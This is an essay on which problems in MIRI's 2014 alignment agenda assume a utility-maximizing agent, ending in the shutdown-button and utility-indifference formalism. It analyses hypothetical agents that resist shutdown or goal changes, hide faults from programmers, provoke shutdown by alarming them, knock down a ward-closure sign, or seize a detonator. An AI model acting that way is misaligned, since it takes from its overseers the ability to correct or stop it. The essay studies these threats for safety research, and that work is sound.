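# Which problems in MIRI's 2014 technical agenda depend on the utility-maximizer assumption

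## The 2014 agenda and the kind of agent it assumed

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a list of open technical problems in building AI systems that are smarter than people and still act in people's interests. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose problems they thought researchers could make progress on immediately, without a superhuman system to study.

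Much of the mathematics around the agenda describes the AI as an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Today's leading AI systems, such as large language models, instead get their behaviour from training on text and feedback, and nobody writes into them a rule for how good each outcome is. Whether a problem from 2014 still applies to these systems depends on the utility function's role in that problem.

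### What the agenda contains

The agenda starts from three challenges. Developers need an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it and a formal way to specify beneficial goals. Because the first version will contain mistakes, they also need an agent that cooperates while they fix it. Each challenge has its own part of the agenda, but four of the six topics are about reliable agents because Soares and Fallenstein found the most workable problems there.

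Those four topics are realistic world-models (how an agent can learn about, and have goals about, a world that physically contains it), decision theory (what makes an action the best one available), logical uncertainty (how to reason about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not had time to work out) and Vingean reflection (how to trust a successor too clever to predict, a problem named after the writer Vernor Vinge). The other two are error-tolerant design (agents that do not resist correction) and value learning (agents that learn from data what people want).

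Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were important, tractable, neglected by other researchers, useful for aligned systems in particular, and unsafe to hand over to an earlier AI. They therefore left out some work they considered crucial, such as program verification, which already had an active research community.

They also wanted theory to come before practical designs, and they use chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player as one that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but the description tells a programmer what the practical shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise account of the problem of general intelligence first, and only later an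 account of why some real system solves it. The agenda's web page, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explains that the research aims at basic concepts because little is known about how such systems will work.

On this reading, which is probably the fair one, the utility maximizer is an ideal, like a search of the full game tree in chess, and not a blueprint. But the analogy is weaker for language models. Chess programs that search approximate Shannon's ideal because their programmers built them to, whereas nobody built language models to approximate expected-utility maximization, so whether a particular model does is an empirical question.

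Six supporting papers accompanied the overview, roughly one for each topic. In July 2016, MIRI added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* announcing a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", for a forthcoming Springer anthology. The title was meant to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on advanced machine learning, that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel.

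The text also changed slightly. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) renamed the part on value learning "Value Specification" and cut the subsection "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" down to a sentence. It added the general claim that the problems face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" alongside an unchanged sentence about encoding preferences as a utility function.

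### Utility and expected utility

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows what the numbers mean. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether they like Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjusting $p$ until they don't mind which they get.

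Suppose that happens at $p = 3/4$. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. Bangkok then gets 3/4, because it is worth exactly as much as a three-quarters chance of climbing from the bottom of the scale to the top. The expected utility of any lottery $L$, with outcomes $O_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, is

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

A ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam has expected utility $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 0.8$. That is higher than Bangkok's 0.75, so an expected-utility maximizer gives up Bangkok for the ticket. If the chance of Cardiff were 60%, it would keep Bangkok.

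The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The 80% ticket now has an expected utility of $0.8 \cdot 5 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 4.2$, which is still higher than Bangkok's 4. The new utilities are $u' = 4u + 1$, the same kind of conversion as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because probabilities add up to one, the expected utility of every lottery converts in the same way, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

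Other conversions do not have this property. Squaring the original numbers keeps the ranking of the three cities but moves Bangkok from 0.75 to about 0.56, so the person who was indifferent between Bangkok and the three-quarters ticket would now have to prefer the ticket. Preferences over gambles therefore determine everything about a utility function except its scale and starting point. This means that a utility of 4 has no meaning by itself. It also means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, that nobody can add or compare two people's utilities without a further assumption about how their scales line up. The same problem arises when someone tries to combine two utility functions in one agent, as in the shutdown-button designs.

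### The four axioms

The holiday example assumes that the person judges lotteries by expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this assumption follows from four conditions on preferences alone.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if it likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, it likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
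- Continuity: if Bangkok lies between the other two, some mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok.
- Independence: if it prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, it also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, changes nothing.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks every lottery as the agent does. The proof constructs this function much as above, assigning 0 to the worst outcome, 1 to the best, and to everything else the probability at which the agent becomes indifferent. The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that the agent contains it, computes it or cares about it.

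Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires most of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the case for completeness depends on what one means by a preference. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the agent satisfies completeness automatically, since it must end up choosing something. If a preference is a considered judgement, it seems reasonable to leave some options unranked. For example, it is not obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Independence is the most disputed axiom, partly because people violate it in experiments.

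The continuity axiom excludes a kind of rule that one might well want in a machine. Suppose an agent refuses any chance of deceiving its operators, however small the chance and however large the benefit. Continuity requires some gamble between the benefit and the deception to be exactly as good as leaving things alone. For this agent there is no such gamble, because any risk of deception makes the gamble worse than leaving things alone, and the benefit with no risk is strictly better. The agent's behaviour may be consistent, but no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function describes it. Some researchers argue that sufficiently capable agents will end up satisfying the axioms anyway, but the theorem itself does not support that claim.

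### Where the text makes the assumption

The clearest passage is at the start of the discussion of world-models, where Soares and Fallenstein write that formalizing intelligence may seem easy because one could "encode some set of preferences as a utility function" and then evaluate the expected utility of running the agent. They object that this is incomplete because it does not specify the set of possible worlds, the probabilities over them, or how to score an agent within a given world. They treat decision theory similarly. The obvious method is to go through the available actions and return the one with the most expected utility, but they object that nobody has defined which actions are "available" or what "would happen" under the ones the agent does not take.

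In both passages they present utility maximization as the naive answer and then criticize it, so the passages are weaker evidence of a commitment than they seem when quoted alone. But none of the criticisms concerns the step from preferences to a utility function.

The supporting paper on correction, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), is more explicit. It states that almost all rational agents have an instrumental motive to preserve their preferences, and a footnote defines rational agents as von Neumann-Morgenstern ones, which "attempt to maximize expected utility according to some utility function". The argument relies on that function. Suppose an agent maximizes $U$, and its programmers realize that they wanted a different function, $U^*$. The agent evaluates the proposed change by $U$, its only standard. A future in which it maximizes $U^*$ will usually contain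 less of what $U$ measures, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the change, even if it fully understands what the programmers intended.

That footnote conflates two claims. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about agents whose preferences fit a utility function, while "attempt to maximize" describes agents that use one. Soares and colleagues close by suggesting, however, that a solution may mean abandoning utility maximization entirely, and admit that they do not know what would replace it.

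Elsewhere the wording is looser. The overview opens with the argument that nearly all *goals* are easier to meet with more resources, and the later warning about resistance to correction is that agents will by default preserve their *preferences*. The agenda sets off fifteen problems in the text, fourteen technical and one philosophical, and their wording varies in the same way.

| Topic | Problem, in brief | What the statement takes the agent to have |
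|---|---|---|
| World-models | Naturalized induction: learning about a world that contains the learner | Some way of scoring it, left open |
| World-models | Ontology identification: finding a goal's terms in a world-model | Goals |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals: identifying the best available action | A set of preferences |
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals: what follows if a fixed procedure chose differently | A decision procedure |
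| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities: approximating ideal probabilities over logical theories | Limited powers of deduction |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical priors: starting probabilities for logical sentences | Limited powers of deduction |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection: reasoning about smarter agents | The ability to reason |
| Vingean reflection | Löbian obstacle: trusting agents with a similar reasoning system | A reasoning system |
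| Error tolerance | Corrigibility: reasoning that allows for the agent's own flaws | The ability to reason |
| Error tolerance | Utility indifference: switching preferences on demand | A utility function that it maximizes |
| Error tolerance | Domesticity: keeping an agent's impact low | Incentives |
| Value learning | Multi-level world-models: building them from sense data | Sense data and a world-model |
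| Value learning | Ambiguity identification: finding what the training data leave open | Training data and a world-model |
| Value learning | Operator modeling: extracting a person's preferences | A model of its operator |
| Value learning | Normative uncertainty: what to do when unsure what one ought to do | Doubt about moral claims |

Only one of the fifteen problem statements, the one for utility indifference, contains the words "utility function". The other fourteen problems may still depend on the utility-maximizer assumption. A statement can mention only "preferences" while the reason for worrying about the problem, or every method anyone has developed for it, depends on numerical utilities.

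### Four things that go by similar names

People easily confuse "utility", "reward" and "goal", and the confusion matters more for trained systems than for the idealized agents of the 2014 agenda.

A system has an explicit utility function if it stores the function and uses it to choose actions. For example, a program might assign a score to each outcome and pick the action with the highest average score. An engineer can find the function in the program and edit it.

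An as-if utility function is one that an observer fits to a system's choices, and it is the kind that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supplies. The traveller choosing between Cardiff and Bangkok has such a function if the choices are consistent enough, whether or not the traveller ever assigns numbers to the options. The function may predict behaviour very well, but it is not a component of the system that someone could find and edit.

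A reward is a number that a training procedure uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The agenda treats reward mainly through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, and a related measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores agents by how well they maximize a reward that depends on what they observe. Soares and Fallenstein object that a high-scoring agent would probably seize control of its own observations and neglect the features of the world that the reward was supposed to track. This objection concerns an agent that pursues reward, whereas training a neural network uses reward to adjust the network, which leaves open what the finished network pursues, if anything. Soares and Fallenstein come close to this distinction elsewhere in the agenda, with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured sex because it led to reproduction, yet people who know this use contraceptives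 without qualms. They use the analogy to show that an agent can understand an intended goal without adopting it. It is also an example of a selection process producing creatures that do not pursue what they were selected for.

Last, a goal may not include numerical values for outcomes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system whose makers wanted it to "cure cancer without doing anything bad". That instruction allows some outcomes and excludes others, but it doesn't determine whether a guaranteed cure in twenty years is better than a 60% chance of a cure in five years. A system could pursue the goal for a long time without having to decide. Turning such a goal into a utility function means adding a lot that the goal did not contain.

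### Statement, worry and tools

For each of the 2014 problems, we can ask separately whether its statement needs a utility function, whether the worry behind it does, and whether the tools people have developed for it do. The agenda does not sort its problems this way. A made-up example shows why a single yes or no for each problem would mislead.

A hospital has a delivery robot, and staff sometimes close a ward by hanging a sign at its entrance. The problem is to make the robot respect the sign. This problem can be stated without referring to utility, and it makes sense for any robot.

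Now suppose the robot maximizes its expected number of deliveries. It makes 10 in a shift with every ward open and 7 with one closed. Knocking the sign down takes the time of one delivery, which leaves 9. That is still more than 7, so the robot knocks the sign down. This worry arises only if the robot trades one quantity against another as a utility function describes. Acting as if it had such a function is enough. If its choices fit these numbers, it will knock the sign down, whatever mechanism produces those choices. A different worry doesn't depend on a utility function. A robot that learned its routes by copying human porters might roll into the closed ward simply because no ward was ever closed in its training data.

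One way to address the first worry is to give the robot 3 extra points whenever the sign stays up. Respecting the sign then scores 10 and knocking it down still scores 9, so the robot no longer has an incentive to knock it down. If the robot has an explicit utility function, the designers can add the 3 points with a line of code. The robot that copied porters has no total to add them to, even if it happens to behave as though it were maximizing one. The designers could retrain it with a reward that includes the extra points, but they would then be relying on the trained robot to weigh signs against deliveries as the reward did. By contrast, a lock on the ward door works on either robot if neither can open it.

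## Whether trained models act as if they had a utility function

Some worries from 2014, like the one about the delivery robot and the sign, apply only to systems that at least act as if they had a utility function. They apply to language models only if training makes the models act this way. According to an argument from the 2000s, sufficiently capable systems will end up acting this way however people build them. Since 2025, researchers have also tested the idea on real models, with mixed results.

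### The coherence argument

Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again and is three pence poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so it will repeat the trades, and a hundred rounds will cost it £3. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

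No utility function over fruit describes this trader, because the banana's number would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's.

The coherence argument generalizes from cases like this. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks it down roughly as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
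2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. So they will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, behave as if they maximized expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do.

Bales's conclusion is only about whether a system acts as if it had a utility function. Bales takes no position on the system's internal workings, because they make no difference to predicting its behaviour.

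Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI later developed it. People who use the argument usually go on to say that advanced systems will acquire resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. If the argument works, much of the 2014 agenda applies almost unchanged to language models or their successors.

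### Preferences with gaps

The theorems that people cite for the argument don't show that violating the axioms leads to a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviews them individually. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to expected utility but doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money pumps, which need assumptions about how the agent behaves.

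Thornley objects mainly to the assumption of completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. The gap remains even if the agent picks one when forced to choose.

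A money pump can make an agent like this lose money, but nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make the losing trades. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may swap them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes a simple policy under which the agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

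If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, following this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. An agent that looks ahead won't enter a sequence in which every remaining option is worse than what it is giving up, so the policy always permits at least one option. No permitted option is worse than a forbidden one. If it were, then by transitivity it would also be worse than the option the agent already turned down, and the policy would forbid it too.

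A committee whose members each have a veto is another example. Suppose one member cares about the egg, another about the album, and both like money. The committee makes a swap only if it leaves no member worse off, so it keeps whichever item it has, even when offered the other plus a dollar. No series of approved swaps can cost it a dollar for nothing, because a member would have vetoed the swap that lost the dollar. Each member may have a utility function, but no single function over the egg, the album and the money describes the committee.

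Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose and wants to model behaviour, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether the system really decides by maximizing. A reader replying under *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of deriving losses. Thornley doesn't seem to need one, because according to the coherence argument *every* violation of the axioms leads to a loss, and one agent that has incomplete preferences and avoids losses is enough to refute that. Losing completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms, because the most careful money pumps for them, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

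An agent that refuses any risk of deceiving its operators violates the continuity axiom. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of deception, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The behaviour is odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny and suffers no sure loss. So the threat of money pumps is no reason to expect capable systems to lack absolute prohibitions.

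### Competition and self-modification

Someone could accept all this and still expect capable systems to lose their cyclic preferences, which do cost money. Developers work hard to make systems competent and drop the ones that perform badly. A system that could rewrite its own code might also remove the flaw itself.

Bales thinks the pressure to satisfy the expected utility axioms is real but weaker than it looks. A money pump requires an adversary who knows the system's preferences and can offer the right trades. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection from more common forms of exploitation, such as fraud, threats or the use of better information. Developers might protect the system better by teaching it about practical matters such as the stock market.

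His example is a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are transitive, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still decide this way despite fierce competition, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

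Self-modification also poses a difficulty, because removing a cycle from a system's preferences is not obviously an improvement by the system's own standard. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor without the cycle. The successor must lack one of these preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C instead. It would then spend resources to get A when it could have had C, which the original system prefers. This doesn't prove that the original system would leave the cycle alone.

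Bales still accepts that optimization will push advanced systems towards approximating expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly describes a force towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is plausible, but the force may be weak, and the argument doesn't establish how close any particular system will get to being a maximizer.

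### Utility functions that fit anything

Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who in 2018 attacked the argument from the other end. Suppose a capable system does behave as if it maximized expected utility. Shah's point is that this excludes nothing. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks this history above all others. Take a robot that spins on the spot until its battery dies. Let

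$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is the history in which it spins until the battery dies} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot maximizes $u$ perfectly. It also shows no sign of wanting resources or minding if someone switches it off.

The fruit trader can be described as a utility maximizer in the same way. Bales points out that we can describe its outcomes as "a banana at time 1" or "an apple at time 3" and give each its own utility. The trader then never ends up with what it started with, and has bought three things it wanted for a penny each.

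The obvious reply is that nobody had such utility functions in mind. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers an agent that lives in a deterministic world and values only the state at some final time. If we apply this restriction to the fruit trader and also know that it likes money, its trades count as a loss again. Its route to the apple no longer has any value, and it could have ended with the same apple and three more pence by not trading.

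This reply works, but the argument now requires evidence that the system cares about final states or some other limited set of outcomes, and money pumps can't provide it. Bales also concludes that the model is informative only if we have substantive knowledge of the system's utilities. Training might provide that knowledge. A developer who rewards a system for finishing tasks, regardless of how it finishes them, has some reason to expect it to be sensitive to outcomes. That is a reason to study training, and it doesn't depend on money pumps.

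Experimenters can avoid Shah's problem by fixing the list of outcomes before they look at the choices, because there may then be no utility function over those outcomes that fits the choices.

### Fitting utilities to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options, to measure how often each model chose one outcome over the other.

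To turn these frequencies into utilities they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. Write $m_x$ for the average utility of outcome $x$ and $v_x$ for its variance. When the language model has to choose between $x$ and $y$, the chance that it picks $x$ is

$$\Pr(\text{picks } x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

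The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

A made-up example shows why this is a real test. Let \$10 have an average utility of 0, a kayak 1 and \$500,000 an average of 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives an 84% chance of choosing the kayak over \$10 and the same chance of choosing \$500,000 over the kayak. These values also fix the predicted chance of choosing \$500,000 over \$10 at 98%. If the language model picks the \$10 half the time, the fit is poor. With 500 outcomes, the formula has 1,000 adjustable numbers to fit choices across almost 125,000 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the language model's scale.

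To test transitivity, they drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the preferences among them formed a cycle, like the fruit trader's. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. This is probably the strongest result in the paper, since answering "A" or "B" for each pair doesn't force the preferences to be transitive.

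The completeness test is weaker, because a model that is forced to choose can't reveal a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues measured how confidently each model chose, and took the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of emerging completeness. On certain questions, some models chose the same letter regardless of which outcome came first (GPT-4o leaned towards "A", Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B"). Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders into a 50-50 preference improved the fit. But a model with a gap could give exactly the same answers. Telling the two apart would require adding a dollar to one side, as in Thornley's example, and checking whether the model then prefers that side.

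In other tests, larger models' utility for a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which expected utility theory requires it to equal. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Rewording or translating the questions changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini very little.

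So there is good evidence for an as-if utility function over answers to questions of this type. Mazeika and colleagues go further and speak of "genuine internal utilities". They trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This shows that the network contains the information, as we would expect of a network that can produce the choices. But a system has an explicit utility function only if it also uses that information to choose, and a probe that only reads activity can't establish that.

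Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions it picked its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before retraining, which they see as a sign that it still used its utilities. This is weak evidence, because the match rate was low both before and after. The researchers also did not locate a utility function and edit it; they adjusted the network until its answers changed, as any fine-tuning does.

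### Whether preferred outcomes motivate the models

If a person prefers one charity to another, we expect them to work at least a little harder when the prize goes to the charity they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They repeated the utility fitting on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in each of the four areas.

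Then they had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translate texts from Chinese. In each prompt, they described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, compared the two texts. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

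This result could mean that the judges were useless or that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman therefore varied other parts of the prompt and kept the judging procedure the same.

| Prompt whose wins are counted | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Urges the model to try hard | No such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
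| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Promises to fund something harmful | Names no sponsor or cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The models wrote better when told to, and the judges could tell. Urging the models to write better made their incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while the prospect of an outcome they preferred added fewer than two words. The effect was no larger for pairs of outcomes that differed more in utility, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

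A utility maximizer that didn't believe in the sponsor would also ignore the promise. The result for harmful causes is some evidence against this explanation, because there a promised consequence did change the quality of the work. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, since training to refuse harmful requests could make a model write worse whenever the prompt mentions something harmful, even if the model has no belief about what the sponsor will do. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost, and they allow that preferences could motivate behaviour in settings they didn't try. They cite 2026 work by Slama and colleagues, which found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

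The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted therefore seem to describe what models choose when asked to choose, including in free text, and not how much effort they put into bringing the chosen outcome about. This is a problem for the idea that an explicit utility function governs everything the system does. It is less of a problem for as-if functions in general, since by Shah's argument some function fits the essay-writing too. But it won't be the function from the choice experiments, and predicting dangerous behaviour from a ranking of outcomes requires the same function to fit both the choices and the essay-writing.

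### How consistent the errors are

A maximizer with the wrong utility function should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models do this. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always gives 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that gives 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

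They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This pattern remained when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it.

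Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

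Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so getting one should take considerable effort. That argument is weak on its own, because developers don't pick systems at random and do put in considerable effort.

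The measurements are also consistent with a stable goal. A mediocre chess player wants to win every game but makes different mistakes in each, so most of the error is variance even though the goal never changes. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives matched what was wanted, so the tasks included few chances to learn a wrong goal. They worry that where the two don't match, bias would come to dominate the error as systems improve.

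These findings can be reconciled with those of *Utility Engineering*, where larger models looked more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues found that the scatter grew with the length of the work. A model could easily be coherent in one-letter answers but not over a hundred actions. The evidence for an as-if utility function is weakest on long tasks, which matter more for the 2014 problems because disabling a shutdown button or acquiring resources takes many steps.

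## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Disabling an off switch takes many steps, and today's models look least like utility maximizers on long tasks. Soares and colleagues instead assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility and asked which utility function would make it accept being shut down. They chose shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and therefore simple enough to study mathematically. They didn't expect engineers to use these methods to attach shutdown buttons to real agents.

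It is easy to program a weak agent to stop when someone presses a button. It becomes hard when the agent can think of disabling the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second machine without one.

### The three-step model

In the model, the agent first takes an action $a_1$. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which before taking a second action $a_2$. The agent knows how likely a press is after each first action, and it chooses $a_1$ expecting to make the best choice of $a_2$ later.

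The programmers have two utility functions. The normal one, $U_N$, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The other, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine the two into a function $U$ that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
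4. It builds successors and sub-agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose the agent gets a fixed utility $c$ for shutting down after a press. It can start by working honestly, resisting shutdown (for example, by hiding a fault from the programmers), or inviting shutdown (for example, by alarming them). Resisting or inviting shutdown takes some effort, which slightly reduces the agent's normal utility.

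| First action | Utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 10 | 0.5 | $5 + 0.5c$ |
| Resist | 9 | 0.1 | $8.1 + 0.1c$ |
| Invite | 9 | 0.9 | $0.9 + 0.9c$ |

The agent resists shutdown if $c$ is below 7.75 and invites it if $c$ is above 10.25. At $c = 10$, working honestly is worth 10, resisting shutdown 9.1 and inviting it 9.9, so the agent works honestly.

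Theorems 1 and 2 in the paper generalize this. The agent will take any given action that makes a press less likely, even one that otherwise lowers its utility, if the shutdown payoff is low enough. It will likewise take any such action that makes a press more likely if the payoff is high enough. The second case can also be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something destructive to make the programmers press it.

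If the normal utilities are doubled to 20, 18 and 18 and $c$ stays at 10, honest work is worth 15, resisting 17.2 and inviting 10.8, so the agent resists. The doubling changes only the scale of $U_N$ relative to $U_S$. $U_N$ still ranks every gamble as it did before, and $U_S$ still ranks shutting down above carrying on.

To choose a safe $c$, the programmers need to know how much normal utility the agent can get, and that amount can change while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. The anonymous *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* retells the theorems as casino gambles to make the point that they aren't specific to shutdown. An expected-utility maximizer has a reason to influence any event that affects how much utility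 it can get.

### Making the agent indifferent

The idea of balancing the two cases comes from *Utility indifference* (2010) by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong imagined an AI that nobody fully trusts and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do so.

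Armstrong's method starts with an event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, that has two possible results. The programmers arrange for one result, $X = 1$, to set off the explosives with high probability. They then group possible worlds that have the same history up to $X$. In each group, let $\mathcal{U}_1$ be the average utility of the worlds where $X = 1$ and $\mathcal{U}_0$ the average where $X = 0$. The utility $u$ of each world $w$ with $X = 1$ becomes

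$$v(w) = u(w) - \mathcal{U}_1 + \mathcal{U}_0.$$

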